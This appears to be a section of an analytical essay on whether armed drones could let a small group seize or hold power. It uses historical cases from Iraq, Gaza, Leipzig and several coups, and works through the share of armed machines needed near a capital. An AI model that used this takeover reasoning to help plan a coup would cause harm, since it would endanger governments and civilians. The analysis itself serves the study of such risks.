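Britain's rule in Iraq in the 1920s is a favourable precedent for replacing soldiers with machines. The Royal Air Force took charge of security in 1922 with eight squadrons, and its aircraft bombed villages that rebelled or refused to pay taxes. This let Britain withdraw most of its large, expensive garrison. The aircraft had crews, but like armed drones they applied force from a distance. But Britain still needed several thousand locally recruited troops, and an Iraqi government that ran the police and collected taxes.

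Gaza is a less favourable case. Israel withdrew its soldiers and settlers in 2005 but kept control of the airspace, the coast and most of the border. It could watch the territory with drones, strike targets and stop goods from entering, but it couldn't choose who governed the people inside. In 2007 Hamas, which Israel regarded as an enemy, drove out its Palestinian rivals and took over. Similarly, gangs in Haiti recently returned to neighbourhoods after drones and police had driven them out.

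These cases suggest that force from a distance can punish and contain a population, but governing people still takes partners on the ground. An attacker who only wanted to stop anyone else from governing could manage with fewer people. An attacker willing to kill on a larger scale than Britain and Israel were in these cases could also manage with fewer, because terror may make people obey even when no one is watching them.

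Machines could also matter because they don't refuse orders. In October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig, in East Germany. Several thousand police, soldiers and militia were ready to stop them, but the authorities let the march go ahead, and the Communist government fell within weeks. The regime had plenty of armed people in the city, but its leaders doubted that they should use them, and some might not have obeyed. One determined person with a smaller force of armed drones might have opened fire. A headcount such as 20 per 1,000 doesn't account for willingness to use force, so it may overstate how many people a ruler with armed machines would need.

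### Which share matters for which task

The risk of leaders being killed depends on the share of drones that are armed, within range and under the attacker's control that day. Ten such drones near a parliament are more dangerous than 100,000 in crates, and their number is a poor guide to how many the country has in total.

An attacker's ability to seize a capital depends at first mostly on how its force near the city compares with the loyal forces that can reach it. Suppose a country has 500,000 soldiers and 5,000 armed drones, so that drones make up about 1% of the total if each counts as one soldier. An attacker takes over 1,000 of the drones near a capital garrisoned by 4,000 soldiers. Those drones would make up 20% of the force in and around the city. If 100,000 more soldiers arrived over the next five days, the drones' share would fall to about 1%, even if none had run out of fuel or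 ammunition.

The attacker would therefore have to win acceptance before the reinforcements arrived. How long that takes depends on what other commanders believe, so no fixed percentage is always enough. In Dahomey, 4% of the army toppled a president, while in Turkey 1.5% failed despite having jets and tanks. A 20% share near the capital could succeed if the other forces hesitated, but fail if they quickly learned that they all opposed the takeover.

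The national total matters for holding power, and it is better counted in people than in machines. That total should include police as well as soldiers, and the most important number is how many of them would work for the new rulers. Even if drones made up half of a country's military aircraft, people who might refuse orders could still do almost all of its police work.

The world total is of little direct use for any of these tasks, because a plotter in one country can't normally use another country's drones or police. Foreign forces matter when they are close enough to intervene, as in Gabon, where the first French paratroopers flew in from bases in Senegal and Congo within a day of the coup.
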